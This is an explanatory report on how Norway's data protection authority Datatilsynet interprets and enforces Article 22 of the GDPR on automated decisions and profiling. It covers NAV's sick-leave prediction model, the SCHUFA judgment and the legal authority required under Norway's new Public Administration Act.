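# Datatilsynet's guidance and positions on automated decisions and profiling in Norway

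## Datatilsynet, Article 22 and how Norway authorises automated decisions

Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, supervises how companies and public bodies use personal data and handles complaints from individuals. It enforces Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which restricts decisions that a machine alone makes about a person, such as an automatic refusal of a benefit. A Norwegian authority normally needs an act or regulation that allows it to make such decisions, and the ministry drafting one asks Datatilsynet for its opinion. Denmark has a separate data protection authority with the same name.

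### The authority and the weight of its statements

Datatilsynet dates from 1980, according to the privacy organisation noyb, and was originally based on a 1978 act. It is a small authority with 65 employees, twelve of them students working quarter-time, according to its latest annual report, *Årsrapport for 2025*. It belongs administratively under the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet), but section 20 of the Personal Data Act bars the government from instructing it in individual cases or in its other professional work. The ministry repeats this rule at the start of its yearly white paper on the authority, *Datatilsynets og Personvernnemndas årsrapportar for 2025* (2026). Datatilsynet can therefore tell a ministry that its bill is inadequate, even though a ministry administers its budget.

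The weight of such a statement depends on its form. Formal decisions bind the recipient. Datatilsynet can order a body to change or stop what it does with personal data, reprimand it or fine it. In 2025 it fined the municipality of Kristiansand 250,000 kroner because a children's helpline website had promised visitors anonymity but shared their data with third parties. The recipient can appeal to Personvernnemnda, the Privacy Appeals Board. Datatilsynet's *Årsrapport for 2024* records that the board decided 28 cases that year and upheld Datatilsynet's decision in 23. In December 2024 the board annulled a fine against NAV, the Norwegian Labour and Welfare Administration.

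Datatilsynet made only 36 decisions on corrective measures or fines in 2025, down from 44 in 2024. The ministry attributes the fall to a heavy caseload, which led the authority to avoid sanctions where it could because they take longer to prepare. In 132 further cases, it found a breach but imposed no sanction. Readers will usually learn more about how Datatilsynet interprets a particular article from its non-binding statements than from these decisions.

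Datatilsynet's web guidance explains the law to a general audience. The guidance itself is not binding, since the duty lies in the law behind it, but Datatilsynet also investigates complaints, so a controller (the organisation responsible for the data) ignores it at some risk. Reports from the regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which Datatilsynet advises selected projects through discussion, each apply the law to one system and are also advisory. In *Sluttrapport fra sandkasseprosjektet med NAV* (2022), on a model for predicting the length of sick leave, Datatilsynet states that its conclusion on the legal basis is guidance and not a decision, and that NAV remains responsible for the assessment.

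Datatilsynet's consultation responses to ministries are not binding. A ministry may disregard them, and the Storting, Norway's parliament, may pass an act that Datatilsynet advised against. Some responses do have an effect. In December 2024 Datatilsynet commented on a proposed register of individual children in kindergartens and schools, and the ministry credits its comments with contributing to a public debate that led to substantial changes in the bill. The ministry chose this example as a success, so it is weak evidence of what usually happens.

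### The GDPR as Norwegian law

Norway is outside the EU, so EU regulations do not apply there automatically. They reach Norway through the Agreement on the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the EU's internal market to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, and the Storting must then give them effect in national law. The Storting did this for the GDPR with the Personal Data Act of 15 June 2018. The GDPR's references to member state law also cover Norwegian law.

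Judgments of the EU Court of Justice are not directly applicable in an EEA country, according to DataGuidance's legal guide *Norway* (2024). They still matter a great deal in practice, because the EEA Agreement is meant to ensure that the same rules apply, with the same meaning, in the EU and in the EEA countries outside it. A Norwegian authority that read Article 22 more loosely than the EU court would work against that purpose.

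The European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities meet, issues guidelines on how to interpret the GDPR. Datatilsynet sits on the Board without a vote and, according to the law firm DLA Piper's guide *Data Protection in Norway*, cannot chair it. It helps write the guidelines, and attended about 150 of the Board's meetings in 2025. The guidelines are not law in Norway or the EU, and courts can depart from them, but Datatilsynet relies on them heavily. The main guidelines on Article 22 come from the Article 29 Working Party, the advisory body that the Board replaced. Their Swedish version is *Riktlinjer om automatiserat individuellt beslutsfattande och profilering enligt förordning (EU) 2016/679* (2017). Datatilsynet cites these guidelines in its report on NAV.

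### What Article 22 forbids and what it allows

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing, with no real human involvement, and that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. If a decision does not meet both conditions, Article 22 does not apply, but the rest of the GDPR does.

The word "right" in Article 22 can be read in two ways. Either an authority may automate a decision until somebody objects, or it may not do so unless an exception applies, even if nobody objects. The Article 29 Working Party took the second view, describing a general prohibition that it justified by the risks to people's rights and freedoms.

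The structure of the GDPR favours that reading. Article 21 already contains a right to object, so Article 22 would add little if it were another one. Explicit consent is one of the exceptions, and an authority would have no reason to collect it in advance if it could automate decisions until someone objected. As the Working Party points out, people mostly cannot see profiling happen, so a right that depended on noticing a decision and objecting to it would protect few of them. Datatilsynet also writes of a ban ("forbud") in the report on NAV's project, although it begins the same passage by describing a right. For a public body, a ban means that an automated decision is unlawful from the first case unless an exception applies.

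Paragraph 2 contains three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the controller.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable measures to protect the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Under Article 22(3), a controller that relies on contract or consent must provide safeguards. These must at least allow the person to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Paragraph 3 does not cover decisions authorised by law, because the authorising law must itself provide the safeguards. A ministry drafting such a provision must therefore both permit the automation and write the safeguards.

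Paragraph 4 is stricter where the decision draws on the GDPR's special categories of data, such as information on health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinion or trade union membership. Article 9 lists ten grounds for processing such data, but only explicit consent (letter a) and a substantial public interest with a basis in law (letter g) can support a fully automated decision. Both also require suitable safeguards. For its sick-leave model, NAV relied on letter b, which covers obligations and rights in social security law. That ground can support a system that helps an official decide, but it could not by itself allow the same system to decide alone where the decision has legal or similarly significant effects.

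Public bodies depend almost entirely on one of the three exceptions in Article 22(2), authorisation by law. The contract exception doesn't cover a person who applies for a benefit, because the applicant has no contract with NAV. Consent is difficult to rely on because it must be freely given, and someone who needs the money is in a poor position to refuse. Datatilsynet explains in the NAV report that authorities usually get their permission to process personal data from acts and regulations rather than by asking each person.

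Public agencies need a basis in national law at two levels. First, the GDPR requires a supplementary legal basis in national law for processing personal data in the exercise of public authority, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. For example, a provision may let an agency collect income data to calculate a benefit, and a caseworker can rely on that provision to use the data. Second, if a machine alone makes a decision that falls under Article 22, the agency also needs a provision that permits this, which Norwegian lawyers call special authority ("særlig hjemmel"). A general power to process data does not automatically include this authority.

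### Profiling without a decision, and a decision without profiling

Article 22 mentions profiling, which people often confuse with automated decisions. The Article 29 Working Party breaks the definition of profiling in Article 4 into three conditions: the processing is automated, it concerns personal data, and its purpose is to evaluate personal aspects of someone, for instance to predict their health, work performance or behaviour. A company that sorts its customers by age to get an overview of them is not profiling, because it draws no conclusion about any individual.

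A speeding fine can be an automated decision without profiling. If a system issues the fine purely on the evidence of a speed camera, it evaluates nothing about the driver beyond that one offence. The decision involves profiling if the system tracks the driver's habits over time and sets the amount based on, for example, earlier violations.

A mortgage application can involve profiling without a solely automated decision. The bank's software works out a credit rating, which is a profile, and a bank employee then makes a meaningful assessment before deciding on the loan. Article 22 does not apply because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The rating still counts as profiling despite the employee's involvement, since Article 4's definition covers "any form" of automated processing. The bank therefore needs a legal basis for the profile and must meet the GDPR's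 general requirements of fairness, accuracy and openness.

Personvernkommisjonen, a privacy commission the government appointed in 2020, ordered a study of how public bodies profile people to choose whom to check. One question was whether selection for a check is itself a significant enough effect to trigger Article 22. If it is, a public body needs special authority for the selection, even when an official carries out the check and makes the final decision.

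### From expert committee to the Storting

Large reforms in Norway often start with an expert committee, which the government appoints and which publishes its report in the official series *Norges offentlige utredninger* (NOU). The government appointed one such committee, Personvernkommisjonen, in June 2020, and it delivered its report, *Ditt personvern*, to the responsible ministry in September 2022. The Public Administration Act of 2025, which replaces the general act of 1967 on how authorities handle cases, also followed a committee report. Smaller changes usually go ahead without one.

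The ministry then writes a consultation paper with its draft provisions and reasons, and invites public bodies, organisations and anyone else to respond before a deadline. It goes through the responses and decides what to change. The government submits the finished bill to the Storting, where a standing committee examines it before the members vote.

The government or a ministry adopts regulations under a power in an existing act, with a consultation but no vote in the Storting. Either an act or a regulation can give special authority for automated decisions, so the Storting may not have debated the automation itself.

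Datatilsynet may respond to the committee's report and again to the ministry's draft. Article 36(4) of the GDPR also obliges the ministry to consult it while preparing legislation on the processing of personal data. How early the ministry must do so is debatable. In *Forslag til lover og forskrifter med betydning for personvern*, Fremstad, Johansen and colleagues (2024) at the University of Oslo doubt that putting Datatilsynet on the ordinary mailing list is enough. They rely on the GDPR's preamble, which places the consultation "in the course of the preparation" of a measure, and so before the draft is finished. They also concede that Datatilsynet could not advise on 180 proposals a year without neglecting its other work, and they find no duty on it to answer them all.

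Their study is the best available count of what Datatilsynet does with the proposals it receives. In its archive for 2018 to 2022, they found 703 proposals for acts and regulations sent by ministries. Datatilsynet responded to about a quarter, 163 by one of their counts and 169 by another. Of the 169, 40 concerned health, care and social services, 25 the police, prosecution and intelligence, and 22 public administration. Datatilsynet paid for half of the students' work on the project, though this hardly affects a count of letters.

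Datatilsynet's silence on a proposal does not mean it approves. Fremstad and colleagues think it left proposals unanswered mostly because it lacked time. Deadlines can also be very short. In 2020, 22 of 25 proposals connected with the pandemic allowed less than ten days. The study is a limited guide to Datatilsynet's influence. The researchers did not follow the proposals to their final form, so the share of its advice that ministries accepted is unknown.

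In 22 cases the ministry had not clearly discussed privacy in its consultation paper, and Datatilsynet raised the matter itself. The researchers think this probably breached the government's own instructions for preparing legislation. Ministries can also leave automation largely undiscussed. One proposal that Datatilsynet answered in 2021 would have amended the Dog Act to let a regulation permit automated decisions, but the ministry did not discuss this possibility further in its paper. Others among the 169 proposals concerned automated decision processes in the welfare administration, automatic checks of passport applications, automated handling of entries in a register of company owners and, during the pandemic, fully automated individual decisions by NAV. Datatilsynet has therefore dealt with automated decisions one proposal at a time, across different ministries and fields.

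Datatilsynet's 2024 strategy for artificial intelligence, *Strategi for arbeidet med kunstig intelligens*, sets nine goals, one of which is to take an active interest in new legislation in the field. The authority undertakes to identify relevant legislative processes and contribute to them, for example through consultation responses where appropriate, but it set no target for the number of responses. Across all subjects, it sent 60 responses in 2024 and 45 in 2025, when complaints from individuals had more than doubled.

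## When a decision counts as fully automated

Article 22 applies only if no human is meaningfully involved in a decision and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. Searches turned up no general web guidance by Datatilsynet on these two tests. Its reasoning on them comes mainly from its discussion of one case, NAV's model for predicting the length of sick leave, in *Sluttrapport fra sandkasseprosjektet med NAV*.

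### The two tests

Datatilsynet requires human involvement to be real. It takes this standard from the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, under which the person involved should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies a machine's result without influencing it does not count as human involvement, even if they sign the decision letter.

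The second test is whether the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect. A decision has legal effect if it affects someone's legal rights, such as the right to vote or rights under a contract. Datatilsynet treats an effect as similarly significant if the decision could affect the person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, if the effect is lasting, or if it leads to exclusion or discrimination. Read literally, the first of these criteria would cover almost any decision. The Working Party's version is narrower because it requires the decision to *significantly* affect the person's circumstances, behaviour or choices. The GDPR's preamble, which GDPR-Text reproduces, gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

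Norwegian administrative law reserves most of its procedural protection for individual decisions (enkeltvedtak), which determine a named person's rights or duties. Datatilsynet decides whether Article 22 applies by looking at how a decision affects the person in each case, even if it is not an individual decision. It finds support for this approach in the preparatory work for the new Public Administration Act. An agency therefore cannot avoid Article 22 just by showing that a decision is a procedural step.

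Some of NAV's decisions plainly meet both tests. NAV explains on its website that a system checks applications against the rules, determines whether the applicant qualifies and for how long, and writes the notice. The system sometimes refuses an application fully or partly, and sometimes alerts a caseworker instead. If it refuses a benefit and no caseworker looks at the application, the decision clearly falls under Article 22. The sick-leave model is harder to classify, because it only produces a prediction and an official makes the decision.

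### A prediction at week 17

NAV must follow up people on sick leave at fixed points. The employer and the employee hold a first dialogue meeting within seven weeks. At eight weeks NAV checks whether the person is doing the required work-related activity or can be exempted. Before week 26 it must consider a second dialogue meeting between the person on sick leave, the employer and whoever certified the illness, usually a doctor. NAV must decide whether to hold this meeting as early as week 17, so its advisers must estimate whether the person will have recovered by week 26.

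NAV suspected it was holding too many unnecessary meetings. It developed a machine-learning model from records of people previously on sick leave, including diagnoses, sick-leave history and information from the free-text fields of sick notes. The model predicts how long a new absence will last. In an early design, the adviser sees a recommendation with three factors that point to a longer absence and three that point to a shorter one. The screen also shows whether the employer and the person on sick leave think a meeting is needed.

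NAV thought it did not need a specific legal provision to show an adviser a model's prediction, because the method was proportionate and NAV needed the data to carry out its existing legal duties. Datatilsynet largely accepted this for using the model but doubted that NAV had a legal basis for training it. Using the model counts as profiling, but Datatilsynet saw little doubt that the processing was not fully automated, because the adviser would weigh the prediction along with other factors.

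The adviser can also add something to the model's prediction, because the model estimates only how long an absence will last. The National Insurance Act (folketrygdloven) requires a meeting unless it is assumed to be "obviously unnecessary". Datatilsynet gives the example of pregnant women, who may be absent for a long time even though a meeting is clearly unnecessary. The same may be true of someone who already receives a partial disability benefit and is on sick leave from their remaining hours while moving to a full benefit. An adviser who calls a meeting whenever the model predicts a long absence is in effect applying the prediction instead of the statutory test.

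### How decision support turns into automation

Datatilsynet's classification depends on how advisers behave, and Datatilsynet acknowledges that the process could become fully automated in practice. It says the risk depends on the advisers' workload, their knowledge of the algorithm, and both the perceived and actual accuracy of the predictions. Advisers go through many cases a day. If the recommendations usually look sensible, they may be tempted to follow them all, and may assume that a system with so much data is more reliable than their own judgement. Datatilsynet asks how easy it would be for a new employee to go against the algorithm. It calls the gradual loss of human judgement "snikautomatisering", or creeping automation.

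A more accurate model therefore weakens human involvement, because advisers have less reason to check its predictions and are more likely to miss the rare bad one. Advisers might also distrust the model and ignore it, which would not create an Article 22 problem but would defeat the purpose of the project.

Datatilsynet recommends several countermeasures:

- NAV should have good routines and train its advisers in how the model works and how to use it.
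- Advisers should receive information they can understand, including an explanation of the individual prediction, so that they can weigh it against other factors.
- NAV must introduce routines for detecting whether decisions have become fully automated.

The last measure provides the most useful evidence, because training advisers doesn't reveal what they do in practice. Datatilsynet does not say how NAV should carry it out, and sets no rate at which advisers ought to depart from the recommendations. Such a rate would be hard to interpret. If advisers follow the model in 97 cases out of 100, they may have assessed every case and found the model nearly always right, or they may have assessed none. NAV could learn more by asking some advisers to record their own view before they see the prediction, or by inserting test cases with deliberately wrong predictions.

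Helsedirektoratet, the Norwegian Directorate of Health, shares Datatilsynet's concern about over-reliance. It suggests routines to help health personnel avoid automation bias, an excessive trust in AI tools that can undermine professional judgement.

Datatilsynet says that keeping a human adviser in the process does not guarantee a fairer result, since people discriminate too. But a flaw in a model that decides alone would affect far more people than an individual adviser's mistakes. If NAV moved to full automation, Datatilsynet would want a new assessment of fairness.

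### Calling someone to a meeting, and not calling them

NAV wanted to eventually automate the whole process. The process would then have no real human involvement, and the only remaining question would be whether the decision had a sufficiently serious effect. Datatilsynet discusses the two possible outcomes separately.

Anyone NAV calls to the meeting must attend, and those who don't can, in the most extreme case, lose their sick pay. Datatilsynet concludes that the decision to call someone to the meeting may reach the threshold in Article 22, which would trigger the ban.

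A person whom NAV does not call to a meeting has no new duty and keeps the right to demand one. Datatilsynet thinks the decision not to call someone may fall below the threshold, provided that people can use that right in practice. This condition matters because the meeting is supposed to help people return to work, and not everyone on sick leave has the resources to ask for one. Datatilsynet thinks good information might solve part of this problem.

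The reasoning on the first outcome is not entirely consistent. Datatilsynet says that a call to a meeting has no legal effect, but then relies on the duty to attend to show that the effect may be similarly significant. A duty backed by the possible loss of a benefit looks like a legal effect. One could reply that the duty comes from the Act, which makes the meeting the main rule, and that NAV only declines to make an exception. The result is the same on both views, because either kind of effect is enough for Article 22.

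In its work on fairness, NAV treated a missed meeting as a more serious error than an unnecessary one, because the Act favours holding a meeting in cases of doubt. Yet under Datatilsynet's analysis, the decision a machine might lawfully make alone is the decision not to hold a meeting. Whether Article 22 applies depends on how a decision affects the person, and a missed meeting imposes nothing on them, even if they go without help they needed.

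Datatilsynet leaves it to NAV to consider whether it can separate the two outcomes in practice. The system could, for example, release some people from the meeting and send every other case to an adviser. The adviser would then have to make a real assessment, although each case would come with the model's implicit recommendation to call a meeting.

### What the SCHUFA judgment changed

Almost two years after the NAV report, the EU Court of Justice ruled on credit scoring in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21, 7 December 2023). SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely a person is to repay a debt and supplies the score to banks and other businesses. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for information about her data and its scoring. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but would not say how it weighted the factors. It argued that it only supplied information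 and that its customers made the decisions.

The court disagreed. It interpreted "decision" broadly and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan to someone with a poor score. The judges also confirmed the Working Party's and Datatilsynet's reading of Article 22 as a prohibition in principle.

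The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not use Article 22 rights against SCHUFA. The bank could not explain the score, because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

Part of Datatilsynet's reasoning is hard to maintain after this judgment. Datatilsynet had written that the decision about the meeting, not the prediction in isolation, could have legal or similar effects. The SCHUFA score was also only a prediction, but the court treated it as the decision because of how others used it. An agency can no longer rely only on an official taking the last step to show that a decision is not fully automated.

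NAV could argue that its case differs from SCHUFA because it would both run the model and decide about the meeting. A person on sick leave would then know whom to ask, and the gap that worried the court would not arise. This argument is reasonable, but it would not help much if advisers followed nearly every prediction, because their decisions would then be fully automated in fact under Datatilsynet's 2022 standard, even without SCHUFA.

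The two approaches could lead to different results in less extreme cases, such as when an adviser reads the file and considers the employer's view but gives the prediction more weight than everything else. The human involvement is probably real under the 2022 reasoning, so Article 22 does not apply, but under SCHUFA the adviser may be drawing strongly on the prediction, and Article 22 may apply. The judgment does not settle such a case, because the court did not say how strong the reliance must be and the facts before it were close to automatic refusal.

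The rest of the reasoning still applies. A prediction remains decision support if it is only one of several factors and advisers regularly set it aside. SCHUFA also did not lower the threshold for a significant effect, so the distinction between calling and not calling someone still holds. The countermeasures have become more important because an agency now needs evidence of how much weight its officials give a score.

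The same question arises for other systems in the sandbox. Datatilsynet's *Reports from the sandbox projects* lists a tool at Helse Bergen, a hospital trust, for identifying patients at risk of rapid readmission, and one at Ahus, a hospital near Oslo, for predicting heart failure. If staff relied heavily on a score from either tool to decide who received follow-up, calling the tool decision support would not be enough to keep the decision outside Article 22.

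### Selecting people for checks

Agencies also use predictions to decide whom to investigate. Lintvedt (2022), in *Kravet til klar lovhjemmel for forvaltningens innhenting av kontrollopplysninger*, examined this for Personvernkommisjonen, focusing on NAV and the tax administration. An agency can select people partly by hand or with algorithms that look for patterns associated with, for example, benefit fraud. The model places people in risk groups because they resemble others in historical data, so it may attribute characteristics to them that they don't have. Lintvedt points out that the model produces only assumptions about risk, and that selecting people on this basis can challenge both the presumption of innocence and privacy.

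Datatilsynet's reasoning about dialogue meetings suggests that the effect of being selected for a check, and so whether it is significant enough for Article 22, depends on what the check involves. Lånekassen, the state agency for student loans and grants, may ask a student for a rental contract to confirm that they live where they say they do. This is a small burden, although it is more serious if the student could lose money by not answering. Some agencies can collect information from third parties, inspect premises and seize material. If an algorithm alone exposes someone to measures like these, the case for applying Article 22 is much stronger.

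SCHUFA supports that case only in part. The court's broad concept of a decision makes it harder to dismiss selection as mere preparation. But a poor credit score almost always led to a refusal, while an inspector who checks a selected person may find nothing wrong. The significant effect would therefore have to come from the check itself or from being marked as a risk. A court in The Hague accepted something close to the second possibility in its 2020 ruling on SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting benefit and tax fraud. It found that a risk report significantly affected the person's private life, but left open whether Article 22 applied.

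### Exam grades and child welfare

In 2020 Datatilsynet questioned the International Baccalaureate Organisation, which runs an international school diploma, about its grading. The organisation had cancelled its exams because of the pandemic and calculated grades by other means. The effects were obvious, because universities use these grades to decide whom to admit. According to Privacy International's *International Baccalaureate grade-predicting algorithm reinforces historical inequalities*, the organisation insisted, against expert opinion, that its model was not an algorithm, and declined to publish it. Datatilsynet asked how the organisation processed the results and whether it complied with seven aspects of the GDPR.

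Datatilsynet then issued a draft decision on 8 August 2020 ordering the organisation to redo the grades, according to O'Hare and Amparbeng's *How Norwegian students' privacy rights might protect their futures*. Datatilsynet objected to grades based on "school context" and "historical data", which could make a student's result depend on how others at the same school had performed. The organisation had until 21 August to respond. It adjusted the results and promised that nobody would receive a lower grade than before, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's commentary *Will ICO have to investigate the International Baccalaureate algorithm?* (2020). The adjustment met the concerns at least in part. It is unclear whether Datatilsynet ever made a final order.

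The case is therefore weak authority on when a decision is fully automated, but it shows that Datatilsynet can act against an algorithmic assessment without first settling that question. In the draft, Datatilsynet told the organisation to rectify the grades, and the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate whether a machine or a person produced them.

Child welfare is another field where decisions clearly affect people. Blom (2026) writes in *Historisk KI-gjennomgang*, an article in the local government newspaper Kommunal Rapport, that a Datatilsynet report concludes that the municipalities of Kongsvinger, Stange and Ringsaker can use AI in their child welfare services. Erlend Methi, Datatilsynet's legal director, hopes the report will help other municipalities that are considering AI. Searches did not find the report itself, so any reasoning it contains on Article 22 remains unknown here.

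Permission to use AI in a service is not in itself permission to automate decisions in individual cases. A decision to remove a child from home would meet the threshold however it is interpreted, so the only remaining question would be how far the caseworker relied on the system. That question is much less pressing for a tool that drafts notes than for one that scores the risk to a child.

### The proposed rewording of Article 22

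In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The current text is worded as a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions (GDPR-Text). The proposed text would instead state that controllers may make such decisions only under one of the three existing exceptions. It would also make the contract exception easier to use, because a controller could rely on it even if a human could have made the same decision.

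The proposal keeps both tests, so an agency would still have to assess whether a human was really involved and how serious the effect was. The change to the contract exception would matter more to banks and insurers than to NAV, which needs authorisation by law in any case. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree to any change to the GDPR. The change must then become part of the EEA Agreement and Norwegian law before it applies in Norway.

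## How specific the law must be before an authority may automate decisions

Article 22 allows a law to authorise fully automated decisions, but how detailed that law must be is disputed. The Storting could give agencies broad permission to automate, debate and pass a specific authority for each field, or pass a general act and leave detailed safeguards to regulations. Searches turned up no text in which Datatilsynet compares these options. Its position can be seen in a letter on housing support from around 2014, its report on NAV's sick-leave model and a two-page letter on firearms licences from 2024.

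### From the 2019 committee to the 2025 act

In its report NOU 2019: 5, the expert committee that reviewed the Public Administration Act of 1967 proposed letting the government use regulations to open particular fields to fully automated decisions. Agencies would not need such a regulation to automate decisions with little impact on the individual. Juristforbundet, an association of lawyers, preferred to put the authority for automated decisions in the Public Administration Act itself. It stressed that this act and the GDPR apply side by side, so an agency that handles personal data must comply with both.

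Searches found neither Datatilsynet's response to the committee nor a summary of it, so its view of the proposal is unknown here. Datatilsynet's *Høringssvar* (2021), a letter from June of that year, is easy to mistake for that response because its first line refers to NOU 2019: 5, but it concerns a report on the courts, NOU 2020: 11.

The Ministry of Justice and Public Security (Justis- og beredskapsdepartementet) presented its bill, *Prop. 79 L (2024–2025)* (2025), on 4 April 2025. The Storting's justice committee heard 24 organisations on 29 April, according to Stortinget's *Innst. 478 L* (2025). The Storting voted for the act on 11 June.

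### What section 11 permits

Section 11 of the new act, in Stortinget's *Lovvedtak 119 (2024–2025)* (2025), starts with a general permission. An agency may automate its case handling, including the decision itself, if it meets the requirements that otherwise apply. There are two limits:

- An agency may not automate a decision if the legal basis for that decision prevents it.
- An agency may not make automated decisions covered by Article 22 without special authority.

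The government can provide this special authority by regulation for particular fields. It can also regulate the development, use and content of the systems. Sections 12 and 13 add safeguards, including an explanation, manual review and published documentation.

The general permission in section 11 is narrower than it seems. "Legal effect" has a broad meaning in the bill, according to Sivilombudet's *Høringsinnspill* (2025), the Parliamentary Ombud's comments on the planned regulation. In the ministry's view, an automated decision has legal effect if it is an individual decision or a necessary condition for one. Granting or stopping a cash benefit is an individual decision under section 7 of the act. An agency will therefore need special authority to fully automate such decisions about people. Section 11 alone is enough for matters such as sorting incoming applications, or for decisions about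 companies, which Article 22 does not protect.

The Storting has thus not approved any particular Article 22 decision in section 11. It has let the government do so field by field.

The act takes effect in 2027, according to Statsforvalteren i Agder's *Ny forvaltningslov* (2026), a county governor's presentation to municipalities. Searches found no exact date. Until then the 1967 act applies, and agencies must find their special authority in the legislation for their own field.

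The planned regulation is also at an early stage. On 3 September 2025 the ministry invited comments on what it should contain, with a deadline of 24 October, according to *Høring* (2025), a submission from Norway's human rights institution (NIM). The ministry asked about the systems and decisions, the right to explanation and manual review, the duty to document a system's legal content, and anything else the regulation might cover. Searches found no draft regulation issued since then.

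Datatilsynet probably did not send a formal response. This consultation is not among the 45 it lists as having commented on in 2025, ten of which came from the Ministry of Justice. However, the ministry was asking for ideas before it had a draft, so Datatilsynet could have replied informally and not counted that reply in its list.

### The case for a broad permission

The best argument for a broad permission is that delay harms people too. Someone waiting for a benefit gains little from a law that forces a caseworker to confirm an obvious result. A computer can also treat identical cases the same way, which different caseworkers may not do. In Stortinget's *Innst. 371 L*, the majority of the committee considering automated housing support cited both speed and equal treatment.

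Public bodies already have experience with automation. Advokatforeningen's *Årstalen 2025* (2025), the annual address of the Norwegian Bar Association, mentions pensions and immigration, and notes that the Auditor General has called for faster progress. It also cites the government's argument, in its digitalisation strategy for 2019 to 2025, that tighter budgets and higher user expectations required the public sector to work in new ways.

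Giving an agency specific legal authority to automate decisions takes time. In immigration, the government first proposed a power to regulate automated decisions in a bill from the 2017–2018 session, *Endringer i utlendingsloven (behandling av personopplysninger)*. The ministry then had to draft the regulation. Its proposal, Regjeringen's *Endinger i utlendingsforskriften* (2019), would let the Directorate of Immigration decide cases without a caseworker and went out for consultation on 3 July 2019. Repeating this process for every agency would take years, even if many of the provisions ended up nearly identical.

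An agency with a broad permission to automate decisions must still investigate the case, give reasons, handle appeals and comply with the GDPR. Section 4 a of the NAV Act gives NAV such a permission. It lets NAV make automated decisions without a new act for each benefit, provided that the case handling is sound ("forsvarlig").

### The cuts in disability benefit

The Parliamentary Ombud's case on disability benefit, SOM-2022-5067, shows that a requirement of sound case handling can leave much unsettled. NAV used a fully automated system to reduce the benefit of people who had other income, without warning them first.

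The Labour and Welfare Directorate, which is responsible for NAV, defended the practice. It accepted that recipients must have a real opportunity to give their views and provide relevant information before the automated decision. It thought they had that opportunity without advance notice, and referred to the information in the original decision granting the benefit. The directorate also cited the preparatory works for section 4 a. According to these, an agency must assess whether each provision is suitable for full automation, and the ordinary rules on guidance, access, reasons and appeal help make the process sound.

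But as Sivilombudet explains, the system could not distinguish income that should reduce the benefit from income that should not. It took its figures from A-ordningen, the register of income that employers report, which did not contain enough detail about the types of income. The system therefore always made some wrong decisions.

Section 4 a settled that NAV could automate, but the parties could still disagree about whether NAV had to notify recipients in advance. Such a notice could have prompted some recipients to explain that a payment should not count. A recipient who received general information when the benefit began might not know, perhaps years later, that a computer was about to treat a particular payment as ordinary income.

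NAV already had a duty to establish the facts, and a more detailed clause would not have added the missing information to the register, so a defender of broad permissions could fairly argue that the legal authority was not the problem. But a ministry writing rules for this particular decision would have had to ask where the income data came from and whether they were sufficient. Sivilombudet suggests a simpler remedy, a general requirement that all the information needed for a correct result exists in digital form and is accurate.

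### The case for a special authority in each field

Fields differ in the data they use, the discretion they allow and the harm a mistake can cause. A special legal authority gives lawmakers a reason to examine those differences before an agency builds its system. It also gives the people affected a proposal they can recognise and respond to.

The Ministry of Education and Research (Kunnskapsdepartementet) took this approach for citizenship and for the introduction programme for newly arrived immigrants. Its bill, *Endringer i statsborgerloven og introduksjonsloven (personopplysninger og automatiserte avgjørelser)* (2020), dealt with personal data and automated decisions in those two acts.

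If a general clause had already covered housing support, elected politicians would have had less occasion to discuss how the authorities may use and keep personal data. In the debate on housing support, Progress Party members wanted a high threshold for using sensitive data and data on criminal convictions, according to Stortinget. They also proposed that the authorities should keep personal data for research for no more than 15 years. Labour members opposed an absolute limit, and they and the Conservatives argued that the GDPR requires an assessment of how long the research needs the data.

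However, a provision limited to one field can still be vague. Section 4 a applies only to NAV, but NAV handles many different benefits. An act may also authorise automation and leave everything else to the ministry, as in the proposed change to the Dog Act.

Separate acts can also repeat the same unclear wording. Several of the special provisions that permit automation exclude discretionary conditions unless the outcome is beyond doubt ("utvilsom"). The ministry acknowledges in the 2025 bill that it can be hard to decide what this means. A programmer has to define "beyond doubt" before anyone has applied, without the case file that a caseworker could read first.

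### The case for a general act with detailed regulations

A general act can give people the same basic rights whichever agency they deal with. The government can then use regulations to explain how those rights work in practice, and it can amend regulations more quickly than the Storting can amend an act. The comments on the planned regulation contain the strongest arguments for this approach.

Advokatforeningen's *Innspill* (2025) finds that section 11 gives agencies limited guidance beyond the obvious point that they must follow existing rules. It recommends that the regulation specify which kinds of decision agencies may automate, how they should ensure they have the necessary information, and how they should check their own systems. Its proposals also cover decisions other than individual decisions, such as starting an inspection, because these can also affect people's legal protection.

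Discretion is harder to regulate, and the ministry left it out of the act because whether an agency can automate a discretionary assessment depends on how the underlying provision is interpreted. The Bar Association and the Ombud accept this legal point but still want the regulation to address discretion. The Bar Association wants it to allow automation of discretionary conditions when the outcome is beyond doubt, and preferably to give examples. The Ombud also wants examples, and distinguishes discretion within clear limits, which an agency can often automate, from an open assessment of what is reasonable.

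Programming can also create new rules. If a provision is ambiguous, a developer must choose one interpretation, which the system then applies to everyone. The 2025 bill states that an agency may make development choices that amount to regulations only if it has the power to issue regulations and follows the procedure for adopting them. Sivilombudet says the regulation under section 11 should repeat this so that agencies discover early when they need a change in the rules. The Ombud adds that a system applying legal standards whose meaning changes over time might need regular revision, but doubts that this would always be feasible.

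The main weakness of this model is that the government may adopt the safeguards late or not at all. Section 11 allows it to issue regulations but does not require it to. The government could authorise automated decisions in one field before adopting detailed requirements for the systems. Sections 12 and 13 would still provide basic protection, but agencies would have to work out many of the details themselves.

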